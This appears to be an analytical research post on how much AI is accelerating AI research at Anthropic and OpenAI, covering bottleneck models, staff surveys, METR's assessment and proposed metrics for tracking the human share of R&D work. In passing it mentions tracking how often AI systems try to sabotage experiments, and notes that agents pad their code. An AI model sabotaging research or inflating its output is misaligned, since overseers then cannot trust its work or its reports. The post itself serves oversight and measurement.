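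Suppose AI does 80% of the tasks and gets ten times as much done per dollar as people do. If each piece of research needs a fixed amount of every task, which is the strictest form of bottleneck, the speed-up is 3.6 times, as under Amdahl's law. Research that used to cost $100 now costs $28, with $8 going to AI and $20 to people.

With weaker bottlenecks, the team can partly replace scarce human work with cheap AI work, for example by running many experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. Dividing Jones's rate of progress by the rate when people do everything gives

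speed-up = [γ × C^(−p) + (1 − γ)]^(−1/p), where p = θ/(θ − 1).

Here γ is the share of tasks that AI does, C is its advantage per dollar, and θ is a negative number that sets the strength of the bottlenecks. As the bottlenecks become stricter, p approaches 1. At θ = −1, p is one half, and the same AI makes research 4.9 times faster.

| AI's advantage per dollar | Speed-up with strict bottlenecks | Speed-up with weaker bottlenecks (θ = −1) |
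|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.6 | 4.9 |
| 100 times | 4.8 | 12.8 |
| Unlimited | 5 | 25 |

The fivefold ceiling therefore holds only if nothing can stand in for the human tasks.

Oddly, the model also implies that people's share of spending can rise as AI's advantage grows, even if their share of tasks stays the same. With strict bottlenecks and a tenfold advantage, people do a fifth of the tasks and receive $20 of every $28 spent, or 71%. With a hundredfold advantage, they do the same fifth and receive 96%. Jones proves that people's share of spending can't fall below their share of tasks, provided the team spends its budget well. If AI accounts for 29% of a team's spending, for example, it must be doing at least 29% of the tasks.

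### The fourfold survey figure

In March 2026, the median respondent in an Anthropic staff survey estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without it. If this was true of the company as a whole, its models should have been improving much faster than before.

Redwood Research estimated how much AI speeds up progress. It defined the speed-up as how much faster staff without AI would have to work for their company to do equally well. A fourfold speed-up in this sense is worth much more than having four times as many staff.

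Faster researchers still need computing power for their experiments. Redwood assumes that the pace of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute means the computing power available for experiments. If that stays the same, fourfold labour makes research about 2.15 times faster. Redwood also attributes about a third of AI progress to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect, so overall progress would be

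2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3 ≈ 1.77

times as fast as without AI, or roughly 1.75.

Redwood thought this very unlikely. Its best guess was that AI made staff about 1.55 times as fast, which by the same formula speeds up progress by only 18%. When Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April, it also described AI's effect as "well short of" a sustained doubling of its pace. But 1.75 is short of a doubling too, and Redwood had no independent measurement of the pace. It doubted the survey partly because it had the impression that well-informed employees believed the gain was closer to 1.5 than to 4.

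Anthropic estimated that doubling progress would require a gain about ten times as large as the one it observed. If that means a 40-fold gain, Redwood's formula would give a more than fivefold increase in pace, so the two disagreed about either what the survey means or how much labour matters.

There were also reasons to distrust the survey method. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6 and found that the results provided little evidence because of the small sample, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one.

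### Faster work and less valuable work

Staff could be right that they produce four times as much without their research going four times as fast. Suppose a researcher used to work 40 hours a week, and AI lets her do the same work in 20. She spends the other 20 hours on extra analyses and tools that would have taken 80 hours by hand, but each of those 80 hours is worth only a fifth as much as an hour of her original work. She now does work that would have taken 120 hours by hand, three times as much as before, but the value of her week has risen only 1.4-fold, from the equivalent of 40 hours of her original work to 56. Participants in METR's May survey reported the same kind of gap between speed and value.

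Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code, and Kwa tried to estimate how much value this added. In a standard economic model, total research output rises to 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times its old level if researchers spent half their time coding before AI and each line is worth as much as before. This assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the result falls to between 2.3 and 2.7.

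Padding in the code would lower the estimated gain in research output further. In METR's first trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for the same kind of task when they could use AI, though this estimate is very uncertain. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold rise in code by 1.8 reduces it to 4.4-fold, which lowers the gain in research output to about twofold. Kwa's central estimate of that gain is 2.5-fold, though others at METR disagree with the modelling. By Redwood's formula, a 2.5-fold gain would make overall progress about 1.4 times as fast.

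Kwa's calculation is less sensitive to bottlenecks than one might expect. If coding and other research work could not replace each other at all, researchers would have no reason to write more than twice as much code, however much AI sped up coding. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, AI would have to make coding 114 times faster to explain an eightfold rise in code written, and researchers would spend only 3.5% of their time coding. Kwa finds this implausible and concludes that the elasticity is at least 0.5.

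That is twice the 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues estimated for software. Their figure comes from autocomplete and covers the steps from code to release, so the two needn't agree. Kwa's conclusion also depends on researchers spending their time where it is most valuable. If they write extra code because it is fun, the eightfold rise is much weaker evidence about bottlenecks.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

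METR's November assessment comes closest to an outside measurement of the pace of progress. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free AI use for the work.

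METR's access was unusually good but limited. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic could also redact any non-public information, and said it did so to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets METR as implying that the full case is stronger than the public one. But METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", so publishing it might not settle the matter.

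The main public evidence of faster progress is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of general AI capabilities. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

Other reasonable methods give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this drop may have occurred because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. According to Mowshowitz, adding the latest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

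Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models at about twice the earlier pace, though METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. This estimate covers well-specified tasks, where it is easy to tell whether a model has succeeded. It may not hold for messier work, where people also seem to keep most of their role.

If the pace really has doubled, Redwood's argument against the fourfold figure looks weaker, because by Redwood's own formula AI would have to make staff 5.3 times as fast to double overall progress. The staff could still have been wrong in March, since METR's estimate covers the year to October and includes newer models. The estimate also measures the total increase over the past pace, and AI may not have caused all of it.

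### What Anthropic said in August

Three months before METR's report, Anthropic estimated a slightly smaller speedup. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI.

The private version was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

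The distinction matters mainly because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling caused by AI as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in November, in its S-1 filing for a public share sale, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the review, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

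Anthropic's August statement and METR's estimate make different comparisons, which matters more for the human share than the difference between 1.97 and 2. Anthropic compared its pace with what it would be without AI, while METR compared it with the pace before October 2025, and things other than AI have changed since then.

### Eighty percent of the increase

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. This is a share of the increase in pace and does not mean that AI does 80% of the work.

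Suppose Anthropic's models used to gain 100 points a year and now gain 200, and that AI accounts for 80 of the extra 100 points. AI then accounts for 80 of 200 points, or 40% of the current pace. If the pace had risen only to 140 and AI still accounted for 80% of the increase, it would account for 32 of 140 points, or 23%.

Neither 40% nor 23% is a share of the work. AI might do only one task in ten and still cause most of the increase, if that task had been delaying all the others. It might also do nearly every task at the same speed and cost as people did and cause no increase.

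The models in the example would gain 120 points a year without AI's 80, so AI makes progress 200/120, or 1.67, times as fast. That is below two, so METR's central numbers are compatible with Anthropic's August statement. The factor would be somewhat higher if the baseline also excluded the help AI was already giving before October 2025.

The 80% figure is less certain than the acceleration, and Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the figure. The strongest public challenge is a comment that nostalgebraist posted after METR's report, in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Coding agents were then too weak to explain that change. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, so the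 cause may have been the same kind of training, adopted later.

METR partly agrees, since it thinks causes other than AI probably played a larger role in late 2025 than they do now. More data should help distinguish the two explanations. A new training method might raise the pace only once, whereas help from AI should keep raising it as the models get better, unless further improvements become harder to find.

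More computing power for experiments is another possible cause of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it, but researchers also use computing power to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that when AI speeds up researchers, a company has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. Allowing for this extra computing power reduces AI's part of the acceleration from 80% to under 50%. By this argument, though, Anthropic added the computing power because AI had made it more useful, so one could reasonably credit AI with some of the acceleration due to computing power too.

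OpenAI's November figures are another reason for caution. Forum user Grendel1209 (2026) points out in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that code per contributor at OpenAI rose about eightfold while the number of experiments per researcher almost levelled off. If AI were doubling the pace of research at Anthropic, one might expect a similar effect at a close competitor with similar tools. The number of experiments is a better sign of research activity than lines of code, but it could stay flat while researchers choose better experiments, or because they have no more computing power.

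### From speed back to the human share

Even if AI had exactly doubled the pace of progress, the human share of the work could still have many different values. In Jones's model with the weaker bottlenecks, progress would double if AI did 29% of the tasks at practically no cost, or if it did every task but got only twice as much done per dollar as people. A doubling therefore can't confirm or refute the 26% figure for AI-led work in Anthropic's R&D Automation Index.

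Redwood's formula gives a more specific answer because it specifies how much labour matters. The table applies it to METR's central estimate and to the two values that would not surprise METR, assuming in each case that AI caused 80% of the increase. The last column assumes that the whole gain comes from doing the same work in fewer hours.

| Pace compared with before October 2025 | Pace compared with no new help from AI | Gain in researchers' speed | Labour replaced |
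|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.23 times | 1.7 times | 41% |
| 2 times | 1.67 times | 3.5 times | 72% |
| 3 times | 2.14 times | 6.1 times | 84% |

The middle row's estimate seems reasonable but depends heavily on the labour exponent of 0.55. Redwood also considers exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible. With 0.7, researchers would have to be 2.7 times as fast, and AI would have replaced 63% of the labour. With 0.3, they would have to be ten times as fast, and AI would have replaced 90%.

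Cotra derives a similarly large gain in a different way. If AI doubles the pace of overall progress by improving algorithms, algorithmic progress itself must speed up about two- to threefold. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so researchers' speed must rise by the square of that, or four- to ninefold. Faster progress also uses up the easiest improvements sooner, so sustaining it takes increasing amounts of labour. Cotra's rough estimate of the speedup needed today is tenfold. Anthropic's staff now informally report a gain of about twelvefold from internal models, which is close to Cotra's figure but relies on people's estimates of their own speed.

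On these assumptions, labour could increase tenfold while progress only doubled. The human share could therefore be a tenth without research moving ten times as fast, as it would if labour were its only input.

METR's result can still rule out some claims if its attribution to AI is roughly right. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) concludes that the result excludes the strongest bottleneck views, in which faster labour hardly helps without more experiments, though computing power could still become the limit later. By Amdahl's law, AI could not have made progress 1.67 times as fast if the work it left unchanged had taken more than 60% of research time and nothing could replace that work.

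But the human share depends on how much computing power researchers had. In the middle row, AI has replaced 72% of the labour if it did not increase the computing power available for experiments. If AI doubled that computing power, researchers would need to be only twice as fast to produce the same pace of progress, and AI would have replaced 50% of the labour.

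## What records could track the share over time

Estimating the human share from the speed of progress also requires knowing how researchers spend their hours and how much computing power they use. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposes 14 metrics. Six would help show how work is divided between people and AI: researchers' time, staff surveys, trials with and without AI, headcount, the use of computing power, and computing's share of spending. Some of the others concern safety, such as how often AI systems try to sabotage experiments. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published some of the proposed metrics.

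### Six measures and how they mislead

Chan and colleagues propose tracking researchers' time with software in which an AI model labels their on-screen activity, such as designing an experiment, reading a paper, prompting an agent or reviewing its output. They would treat a shift from ordinary research to directing and reviewing AI as strong evidence of automation. The software would not record a researcher solving a problem on a walk, and it would count tired and careful reviewing time the same.

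A time log also records only people's hours. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Some may get a month's work done in that time while others get no more done than before, so hours alone don't show how much labour AI replaced.

Staff surveys are easy to run. Chan and colleagues suggest asking how many hours a week AI saves on each kind of task and whether it could replace a newly hired junior researcher. But people judge their time savings poorly, and surveys can also miss tasks that are no longer part of the job. A researcher whose agent has formatted her data for a year may no longer think of formatting as her work, and so report no saving. METR criticized an Anthropic staff survey partly for the granularity of its questions. A survey that offers only "twofold" and "fivefold" as answers, for example, can't show a rise from twofold to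 threefold. A reader of Redwood Research suggests having outsiders write the questions, since companies may not know what to ask.

A trial can compare people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI. The gap between the last two is especially useful because it shows what people still add. Suppose AI alone finishes 60 of 100 tasks and people with AI finish 85, so people add 25. If AI alone finishes 80 a year later and people with AI finish 88, people add only 8, even if they work the same hours. The result depends on the rules, since someone allowed only to approve or reject the AI's work will add less than someone allowed to take over. It is also hard to find equally skilled participants every year.

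Headcount is easy to compile, and outsiders can estimate it from LinkedIn. But a company may cut staff because it is short of money, and hiring doesn't show that people are keeping their share of the work. Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable until AI can do all of the work, so a company might employ more researchers even as each one does a smaller part of the work.

If a company's own agents use a growing amount of computing power relative to its customers' use, that suggests the company is automating more, not just growing. But computing use also changes for other reasons. In August, OpenAI restricted its Astra models to more secure research environments. The number of chips assigned to them for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) fell by 59% in the following week, and increased use by other models offset about 85% of the drop. A chart of computing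 use would show a big change even though no work had shifted between people and AI.

The last of the six is the capital share of spending:

capital share = computing costs for R&D / total R&D spending × 100.

Suppose a company spends $60 million on training and experiments, $10 million on agents for its researchers and $30 million on pay. Its capital share, which counts everything except pay, is 70%. If it doubles the budget for training and experiments, the share rises to 81%, even though people and agents divide the work as before. Leaving out training and experiments avoids this problem, and agents then make up 25% of the remaining spending in both cases. That percentage would still fall if agents became cheaper while doing the same work.

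The feasibility and sensitivity ratings in the table come from Chan and colleagues. Sensitivity means how much a company or its staff might mind disclosing the data.

| Measure | Feasibility | Sensitivity | Who could collect it | Examples so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time | Moderate | Low to moderate | Companies, with software made by outsiders | OpenAI published total agent and human time, but not what people did |
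| Staff surveys | High | Low | Companies, with questions written by outsiders | Anthropic published staff estimates of their gain |
| Trials | Moderate | Low to moderate | Companies or research groups | Google and METR published trials |
| Headcount | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Companies, or outsiders using public profiles | Anthropic showed METR staffing data |
| Computing power | Moderate to high | High | Companies, with rough estimates by outsiders | Anthropic published part of its allocation |
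| Capital share | High | Moderate | Companies | OpenAI published AI use per researcher, without pay |

OpenAI's spending data show why these measures should be tracked together. Willison (2026) describes a chart in which the median researcher's daily AI use is near zero in February, about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. If a researcher costs $1,500 a day, AI's share of the combined cost rose from 9% in June to 29% in late August. Willison could only guess why. Researchers may have handed over more of their work, or they may have left more agents running while doing much the same work themselves.

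Agent running time rose just as fast. According to OpenAI, it was still below human working time before June, so AI's share of working time rose from under 50% to 76% by mid-August. People's part in the research probably did not halve over one summer.

### When the mix of work changes

A record that runs for years must also account for changes in the work. Suppose people at a firm spend 60 hours coding and 40 hours directing and checking the work. Later the firm does three times as much. At the old speeds this would take 180 hours of coding and 120 hours of directing and checking, but AI now does 90% of the coding. People do the other 18 hours of coding and all the directing and checking, for a total of 138 hours. Their share of the work has fallen from 100% to 46%, but they work 38 more hours than before.

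This calculation uses a frozen basket, a list of tasks fixed at the start, like the one behind Anthropic's index. It omits tasks that didn't exist then, such as supervising agents. If people also spend 60 hours on that supervision, they work 198 of the 360 total hours, or 55%, and the frozen basket overstates the fall in their share by nine points.

The 60 hours spent supervising agents count differently when measuring how much labour AI has replaced, because without AI there would be no agents to supervise. The firm's work would then take 300 hours. People now spend 198 hours on it, or 66% of that total, so AI has replaced 34% of the labour.

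| What counts | People's hours | Total hours | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| Later, original tasks only | 138 | 300 | 46% |
| Later, with supervision as a new task | 198 | 360 | 55% |
| Later, compared with the same work without AI | 198 | 300 | 66% |

Whether a frozen basket overstates or understates the fall in the human share depends on who does the new work. If AI did another 140 hours' worth of analyses that nobody used to do, people would do 198 of 500 hours, or 40%, and the frozen basket's 46% would understate the fall.

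Epoch AI wants to add missing tasks to its list and re-rate the list as AI improves. If it did both at once, nobody could tell how much of a change came from AI and how much from the new tasks. Statisticians who measure inflation have a similar problem with new products, and one solution is to price both the old and new baskets for the same period.

For example, the human share on a list from 2026 might fall from 80% to 60% in a year, while a new list, drawn up in 2027 and rated in the same month, might give 66%. The six-point difference between the lists would come from changes in the mix of work. The company would then measure the next year's change from 66%, and report the 20-point fall on the old tasks separately from the six-point difference.

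### A record that a company could keep

A workable record could start with an app that asks each researcher, at two or three random moments a day, what they were just doing. Over two working weeks, this gives about 25 answers per person. If 30% of the answers are "checking AI output", people spend about 30% of their time on it. This method includes thinking away from the screen, and it avoids the double counting in METR's second trial because each answer covers a single moment. People who are concentrating hard may ignore the app, so they should be able to answer later the same day.

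The activity categories have to stay the same from wave to wave, and the list in Chan and colleagues needs a change first. It has one category for writing and debugging code and another for directing AI coding assistants, but a researcher who asks an agent to fix a bug is doing both. Two short questions would solve this. One would ask about the stage of research, such as designing an experiment or analyzing the results, and the other whether the person was working by hand, directing AI, checking its output, correcting it or waiting for it.

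Sampling random moments shows where people's time goes but doesn't follow a job from beginning to end, so the company would also draw some working days at random and trace every task that staff finished on those days. Each entry would list the hours people spent and the pay for those hours, the cost of the AI at both list price and the price the company paid, an estimate of the hours the task would have taken without AI, and whether anyone used the result.

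Decisions need their own record, because a ten-minute decision can redirect months of work. Chan and colleagues suggest a checklist for major decisions, such as whether to start a large training run. People would mark whether AI produced the options, made a recommendation they adopted with little change, or pointed out a risk that changed their minds. Companies could attach the checklist to the forms they already use to approve training runs. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers may understate AI's role to protect their reputations.

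Outside raters would judge who led each sampled task, on Epoch's scale from AL0 to AL5. They should not know which year a task comes from, since raters who expect automation to rise may score later tasks higher. Each later wave should also include a few tasks from the first. If raters score a task AL3 in 2027 and the same task AL4 in 2029, their standards have changed.

Finally, people would do a small random part of the work without AI. Suppose a typical task takes two hours with AI and six without. If people did one task in 50 without AI, 50 tasks would take 104 hours instead of 100, or about 4% more time. The company should draw these tasks from its task list instead of asking staff to volunteer them, because developers in METR's study held back the tasks where they expected AI to help most. Some people would still refuse. The record should include each refused task and the person's estimate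 of how long it would have taken, so that readers can judge how much the refusals might affect the results.

### How many people it would take

Suppose the human share varies between individuals with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the company wants to detect a five-point fall in the average. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real fall. If it samples different people each time, the number it needs per wave is

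n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² / 5² ≈ 251.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. If the company follows the same people in both waves, and their shares in the two waves have a correlation of 0.7, it can multiply the number of people it needs by 1 − 0.7, which leaves 76.

The saving is so large because much of the variation comes from lasting differences between jobs. An engineer who keeps servers running may hand most of the work to AI, while a theorist may hand over little. Comparing each person with their own earlier result removes most of this difference. Larger changes are much easier to detect, so detecting a ten-point fall would take about 63 people per wave with fresh samples, or 19 with a stable group.

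These numbers are a minimum, because they assume that the record measures each person's share exactly. With only 25 answers per person, a share near 50% has a standard error of ten points from chance alone. If the 20 points and the 0.7 describe people's true shares, the group has to grow from 76 to about 139. With 100 answers each, 92 people would be enough, though they would probably get tired of answering.

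Some people will also leave between waves. If a quarter did, the company would have to start with about 185 people to keep 139. Those who left might be the people whose work AI had taken over, and the group would include no new employees. A small fresh sample in each wave would show whether the group still resembled the rest of the staff.

The trial without AI needs many tasks because showing that a threefold speedup has become fourfold is much harder than showing that AI makes people about three times as fast. If task times typically differ from the average by a factor of 2.7 in either direction, detecting this change takes about 190 tasks without AI in each wave. If people do one task in 50 without AI, each wave needs 9,500 tasks in total. A group of 139 people who each finish ten tasks a week would need about seven weeks, and the trial would add roughly 760 hours to their work, or five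 to six hours each. Good forecasts of how long each task should take would reduce these numbers.

### Which results would support each view

If the human share is falling fast, human hours per finished task should keep falling on both the old and the renewed task lists. A job that took 100 hours without AI might take people 40 hours in one wave and 15 in a later one. Time spent directing and checking would also fall, instead of absorbing the hours saved on coding. Raters would move tasks from AL3 to AL4, and people would add less over time to what AI can do alone. A rise in AI's share of code or spending would not be enough to show that the human share is falling fast.

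If human effort keeps pace with the work, a task twice as large should take a person about twice as long with the same agent. Because agents can pad their code, raters would have to estimate each task's size without looking at the agent's output, for instance as the hours it would take without AI. If doubling the size raised human time by only about 40%, effort would grow with the square root of size, which is the middle case that Liang's model rules out. The view that effort keeps pace would gain further support if human hours for a task of a given size leveled off well above zero even as agents improved.

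A company could find both patterns at once, as in Liang's simulations. The main question would then be whether the hours for a given task levelled off or kept falling towards zero.

A trial would support the view that joint work has no percentage split if it showed that people and AI could do little without each other. If each finishes 5 of 100 tasks alone and they finish 80 together, nearly every result depends on both, and any split is a convention. But if people alone finish 30, AI alone finishes a different 50, and together they finish the same 80, then 30 to 50 is a natural split. The view would also gain support if trained raters with the same evidence often disagreed about who led a task, or if the human share of hours fell while the human share of decisions rose. If the raters mostly agreed and all measures of the human share fell together for several years, the downward trend would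 be meaningful even though nobody could state the exact share of credit.

Chan and colleagues point out that AI might do nearly all of the research while people still set its direction and limit its speed. If setting direction took 3% of the work, handing it to AI would lower the human share by only three points. A study designed to detect a five-point change would probably miss this, even though progress might speed up dramatically. This is the best reason to report decisions about direction separately instead of averaging them with the rest of the work.

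### Privacy, gaming and secrecy

A company can log everything an agent does, but Chan and colleagues note that continuously monitoring people is neither practical nor socially acceptable. Asking staff short questions at random moments is less intrusive than monitoring their screens, but they may not answer honestly if their manager can see that they spent an afternoon waiting for an agent. An outside organization could hold the individual answers and give the company only averages.

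Anthropic (2026) linked survey answers to Claude usage records through a system designed to protect privacy. People who used Claude in the most automated way expected AI to take on more of their tasks in the next year, a pattern that could be found only by combining the two sources. The same approach could link researchers' answers to their agents' logs without revealing anyone's conversations.

Small groups are harder to protect. OpenAI's chart of task success omits any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Under a similar rule, a company with data on 76 people could report one average for the whole company but not separate averages for, say, ten teams. Chan and colleagues want companies to compare safety research with capabilities work, and detecting a five-point fall in each would take at least 76 people in each group.

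Companies may want to understate automation for fear of regulation, or overstate it to sell their agents. The Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR studied its progress. Employees also have reasons to distort the figures, especially where AI use affects their performance reviews. A company would find the record harder to manipulate if outsiders chose the random moments and tasks, and the company published the categories and calculations before the first wave. Outsiders should also check some of the entries against the original logs.

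Those outsiders need to be both independent and well informed, which can be difficult. METR relies on donations, but it still needs the companies' cooperation. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on answers to more than two dozen questions about Anthropic's report. An outsider with only the published figures can't ask why one of them changed.

Secrecy is probably the biggest obstacle. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that AI companies rarely share the kind of data OpenAI released in November on how well its models predict text. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's own figures in response, so companies may be more willing to disclose data once a competitor has done so. But data on computing power could reveal a company's plans, and Chan and colleagues note that in 2024 many leading companies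 stopped disclosing how much they used for pretraining.

A company could publish changes in the human share without revealing its budget or the projects involved. If it insists on redactions, the terms of METR's assessment are a useful precedent. They allowed METR to say whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether the conclusions depended on what was missing. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A tracking agreement could go further and list a few figures that the company may never redact, such as the average human hours per task.

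For the most sensitive data, Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments, perhaps with published averages for the whole industry. If the average covered only two companies, each could work out the other's figure. For example, if the average were 40% and one company's figure were 30%, the other's would have to be 50%. With five or six companies, the average would reveal much less about each one, but it could also hide a steep fall at one of them.

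OpenAI thinks it and other AI companies should be required to publicly track their progress toward self-improving AI. A legal requirement would help mainly by keeping companies reporting over time. Companies can stop voluntary reporting whenever they like, and Google may already have stopped publishing the share of its code written by AI.
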